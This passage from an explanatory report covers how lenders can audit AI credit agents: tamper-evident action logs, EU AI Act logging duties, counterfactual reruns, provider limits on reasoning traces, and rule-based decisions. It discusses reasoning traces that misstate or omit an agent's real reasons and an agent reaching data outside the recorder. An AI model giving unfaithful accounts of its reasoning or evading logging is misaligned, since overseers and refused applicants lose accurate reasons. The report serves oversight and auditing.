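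They tested this by editing a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The chain of hashes exposed every edit except the one to the final event, which had no later record to check it against. Calculating a further fingerprint for every batch of 100 events exposed that edit too. Neither method could detect a firm that kept two complete versions of its log and showed them to different people. To prevent this, they publish each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain, where the firm can't replace it later.

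Recording added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network. Most of these measurements come from synthetic workloads, and a lender would probably spend much more on connecting its systems and storing documents. It may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service can be simpler and cheaper when both sides already trust it, and a lender could agree on one with its supervisor.

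None of this proves that the log is complete. If the agent can reach a database without going through the recorder, that access won't be logged, and the remaining hashes will still match. The lender can reduce this risk by routing all the agent's tool calls through the recorder and by comparing the log with outside records, such as the credit bureau's list of requests. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which the software must record certain decisions, such as a refusal to let the agent act, before anything else happens. A record written only afterwards could not prove that the check came first.

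The main privacy risk is that the log becomes a second store of bank statements and medical notes. Sharif's format reduces this risk by keeping hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. But a hash can only confirm that a document is the original. The lender must still store the document somewhere to read it or rerun the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key. The lender could then give an examiner the keys to three events out of 1,000 and keep the rest private.

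An action record with these protections is most useful for enforcing limits and assigning responsibility. It is also what makes a later rerun possible.

### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

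Article 12 gives a detailed list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include reasons or a reasoning trace. For a credit agent, the article requires only that the logs cover events relevant to the three purposes. The lender's record above would probably be enough, and a less detailed one might be too. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, suggests logging each use of the model with related information, and tracking the data and training runs behind the model.

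Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and has a separate rule for financial institutions. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for a refused applicant who first learns of a problem a year later. In the US, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and other recorded information they used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A lender would therefore be unwise to delete the agent's retrieved documents after six months.

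*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither of the two main standards meant to support Article 12 was final by June 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international standard as a final draft. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier draft of that standard covered errors, failed operations and human interventions but did not impose a fixed format. Two firms could follow the standard and still produce logs that a supervisor can't easily compare.

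Sharif's format is more specific, but it is one author's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and it expires in February 2027. It also misstates the law by dating the logging duty to August 2026 and saying that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), also submitted to the IETF, proposes a format for agents' conversations. Another IETF draft links a user's intent to the permissions an agent received and what it did. A firm could build on any of these, but none is an agreed standard for agent logs.

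### Rerunning the decision with one fact changed

To find out whether the payments to the debt adviser mattered, the lender can rerun the application without them. Deleting them would also change the applicant's balance, so a cleaner test would replace the adviser's name with that of a supermarket and leave the amounts alone. Suppose the agent approves the loan in 31 of 100 runs with the original statements and in 82 of 100 with the altered ones. The difference is 51 percentage points. Because chance affects both results, the lender should also calculate a 95 percent confidence interval:

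(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ is 0.82, p₂ is 0.31 and n is the 100 runs of each version. The square root is about 0.060, so the margin is about 12 points on either side and the interval runs from 39 to 63 points. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. If the agent approved 80 of 100 runs of one version and 75 of 100 of the other, the margin would again be about 12 points, and the lender could not tell whether the payee's name mattered. To reduce the margin to 5 points at the same approval rates, the lender would need more than 530 runs of each version.

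The result applies only to this application and this version of the model. An applicant with twice the income might get the loan whatever the statements contained. The lender would have to repeat the test on many applications to learn how the agent generally treats payments to debt advisers.

Reruns also can't show for certain why the agent refused the loan on 12 November. It refused in 69 of 100 runs with the original statements and in 18 of 100 with the altered ones. If these rates are exact, at most 18 of the 69 refusals would have happened anyway, so at least 51 of them, or 74 percent, depended on the payee's name. The refusal on 12 November could belong to either group, so the lender could reasonably tell the applicant that the payments were probably, but not certainly, a main reason for the agent's proposal. The test doesn't cover the officer, who could have rejected the proposal.

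The lender must control everything else that could change between runs. It should give the agent the stored credit report, because the applicant's score may have changed since November. It must also disconnect the tool that sends refusal notices, or the applicant could receive dozens of them. If the agent asks for a document it didn't open the first time, the lender has no stored copy to give it. And if the provider has retired the model, a rerun on its successor tests a different system.

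Providers limit these tests in other ways. A lender might want to set the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs, but current Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to its models' reasoning. *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explains that the company's software accepts the setting in thinking mode but ignores it. With these models, the lender has to measure the variation by repeating the run.

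Some of the researchers' tests of traces are even harder to run. In one, Zaman and Srivastava added a hint but kept the model's old reasoning. With GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI removes any earlier reasoning that follows an edited message. Several Claude models have a similar check and may return an error. A lender that rents one of these models can change a fact and have the agent reason again, but it can't change the fact while keeping the old hidden reasoning.

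The cost depends on how many facts the lender tests. At an assumed 20 cents per run, comparing two versions of one application, with 100 runs each, costs $40. Testing ten facts would take 1,100 runs, including 100 of the original, and cost $220. A lender with 1,000 refusals a month would spend $220,000 to test them all, so it would probably test only complaints and a random sample. It should also treat a single weak result with caution, because even if none of the ten facts mattered, ten independent tests at the 95 percent level would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one apparent effect.

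Each rerun also sends the applicant's bank statements to the model provider again. The lender could first replace names and account numbers, then check that the approval rate stays roughly the same. Reruns help applicants who want to contest a decision and regulators looking for discrimination. They do little to limit harm while the agent is working, because 200 runs before each trade would take too long.

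### Treating the trace as evidence to check

The reasoning trace can help the lender choose which fact to change. Suppose the trace for the refused loan contains two statements, that repayments would take 43 percent of the applicant's income and that payments to a debt adviser suggest financial trouble. The action record shows that the calculator returned 34 percent, so the first statement is wrong. The reruns support the second. The lender has now found two problems it might otherwise have missed, without having to assume that the trace was faithful.

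Traces often omit decisive factors, so the lender should also rerun the decision with changes to some facts that the trace leaves out, and it should not copy the trace into the refusal notice as the official reason.

Designers of agent logs disagree about whether to store the agent's reasoning trace. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes logging an agent's deliberation alongside its actions, and says a log should be faithful to the agent's internal behaviour. Logging can't guarantee this, because a trace can be recorded exactly and still misrepresent that behaviour. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave traces out because they vary between providers and versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid logging them.

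These are good reasons to keep the trace out of the action record, but not to delete it. A firm could store it separately, label it as text the model generated, and let fewer people read it. Investigators could then use it as a lead without mistaking it for a record of what the agent did.

### What model providers let customers see

A firm can store the full trace only if it can get it, and the largest US providers do not normally supply it. Anthropic never returns the raw trace through its standard settings. By default, current Claude models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, though the customer can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers optional summaries. In some settings it also returns encrypted reasoning, which the customer can send back with the next request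 but can't read. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 series, with optional summaries and encrypted "thought signatures".

Some Chinese developers are more open. DeepSeek returns the model's chain of thought in a separate field. Moonshot's instructions for Kimi K3.1 Pro also describe a field with reasoning content, which the customer must include in later requests. A firm can also get raw traces from a US model whose weights are public. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers this for the company's own open models. But a regulated firm may prefer a particular provider for other reasons, such as security or accuracy, and a raw trace can be as unfaithful as a summarised one.

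Summaries can leave out factors that the full trace includes. If traces include the decisive factor in 70 percent of cases, and summaries keep it in 80 percent of those, the factor appears in 56 percent of summaries. Some Claude models also write short progress updates for the person watching the agent. When a customer asks for summaries, these updates look the same as summaries of reasoning, so an examiner could mistake a status message for the reason behind a decision.

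Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in the final answer does not reliably get around this. Anthropic warns that several models may refuse such a request, and any answer would be new text rather than a copy of the trace. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse as a reason for these limits, and OpenAI describes its rules for removing reasoning as partly a safeguard against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output.

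A large customer may be able to negotiate access to the full reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of its Claude 4 models in rare cases to contact its sales team. It is unclear whether that offer covers the newest models or what conditions would apply. A bank could also ask for a more limited arrangement, in which it stores the encrypted reasoning and the provider agrees to decrypt particular traces for a regulator or court. The contract would have to require the provider to stay able to decrypt them for as long as the bank keeps its records. This would protect the provider's secrets better than giving the bank every trace in readable form, but the bank could not check its own agent's reasoning in daily use.

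The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives a reason for keeping traces confidential. The forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, wants developers not to train models to produce traces that look good, since this could make the traces less informative. It declines to recommend publishing traces because public attention might push developers to tidy them up. Its members also benefit commercially from secrecy, but the argument has some merit. Confidential access for an examiner would create less of this pressure than publication.

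### How long to keep a trace

A trace can contain more sensitive information than the documents the agent read. An agent might infer from a few pharmacy payments that a loan applicant is ill, and the lender would then hold a written guess about the applicant's health. A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows* notes that detailed traces of agents' work may need masking, access controls and retention rules.

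The lender should set its rules for retaining traces before a dispute begins, so that it can't keep helpful traces and delete embarrassing ones. A sensible rule would be to keep each trace for as long as an applicant or regulator can challenge the decision. If the trace counts as information the lender used to evaluate an application, Regulation B would require the lender to keep it for at least 25 months. After the retention period, the lender could delete the text and keep only its hash, which Sharif's format allows. The lender could then use the hash to confirm that a copy found elsewhere was genuine.

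Another way to delete an encrypted trace is to destroy the key. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying the key to one event isn't enough, because the software can recalculate that key from one that covers the whole batch. They also leave open whether destroying keys would satisfy the GDPR. A lender that expects many deletion requests should settle that question with its lawyers before it stores any traces.

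Customers usually pay for reasoning tokens whether or not they can read them, so storing a trace adds little direct cost. The staff time needed to check it costs more. Traces are most useful to investigators who need a lead, for example when they suspect market manipulation, and to engineers looking for a fault.

### Letting readable rules make the decision

The lender could avoid much of this work by having the language model only fill in a form and having ordinary code apply the lending policy to it, as with the readable scorecard for refused loans. Suppose the policy approves applicants whose repayments are at most 40 percent of income, who have been in the same job for at least 12 months, and who have missed no payments in the past six months. If the model enters 34 percent, 14 months and no missed payments, the code approves the loan. If the model had entered a missed payment, the code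 would have refused the loan, and the missed payment would be the actual reason because the code applied that condition.

The research behind this idea predates today's agents. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a chain of steps that included computer code, and a conventional program then ran the code to get the answer. They called the explanation faithful because the answer came from running those steps. But they acknowledged that nobody could see how the model produced the translation. If the model mistranslated the question, the program would run the code correctly and still return a wrong answer.

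In the lending example, the opaque step is the one in which the model fills in the form from the documents. If the model mistook a payment the bank had delayed for one the applicant had missed, the code would refuse the loan for a reason that accurately described the calculation but was false about the applicant.

The choice of fields therefore determines how much the model still decides. The applicant can check "months in current job", but a field such as "financially stable, yes or no" would let the model decide that the payments to the debt adviser make the applicant unstable, and the reason on the notice would not show this. The lender could test for this by changing the payee's name, running the extraction 100 times, and checking whether any fields change.

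Later work tries to make the translation more reliable. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, uses language models to turn written policies into formal logic, with optional human guidance. When accuracy is critical, the software translates a statement several times and checks whether the versions mean the same thing. Disagreement warns of a possible error, but the check can miss an ambiguous sentence that every attempt misreads in the same way. People can review the translation of a lending policy once and reuse it for thousands of applicants, but each applicant's documents need a new translation.

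The 2026 designs for agent logs include a weaker version of this arrangement. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the model proposes an action and a separate check allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. When the check denies a $20,000 loan because the limit is $15,000, the stated reason is faithful. When it allows a $12,000 loan, the rule explains only why the agent was permitted to approve it, not why it chose to. A firm that wants faithful reasons for every decision must use rules to determine the result, rather than only to block some of the model's choices.

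Writing and maintaining the rules takes time, and the lender loses details that don't fit any field, such as an applicant's reasonable explanation for an old debt. If the model flagged applications with such details for an officer, the officer would have to record their own reasons. The privacy risk is lower than with a full trace because the decision depends on a few recorded facts. The lender must still keep the source documents for as long as an applicant can dispute what the model entered.

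This approach suits decisions in which a person has a right to the reasons and the firm can write its policy in advance. It also makes the firm's choices easier to challenge. Under the rules above, the payments to the debt adviser don't count because the policy doesn't mention them. If the lender wants them to count, someone must write a rule saying so, approve it and defend it to the applicants it affects.
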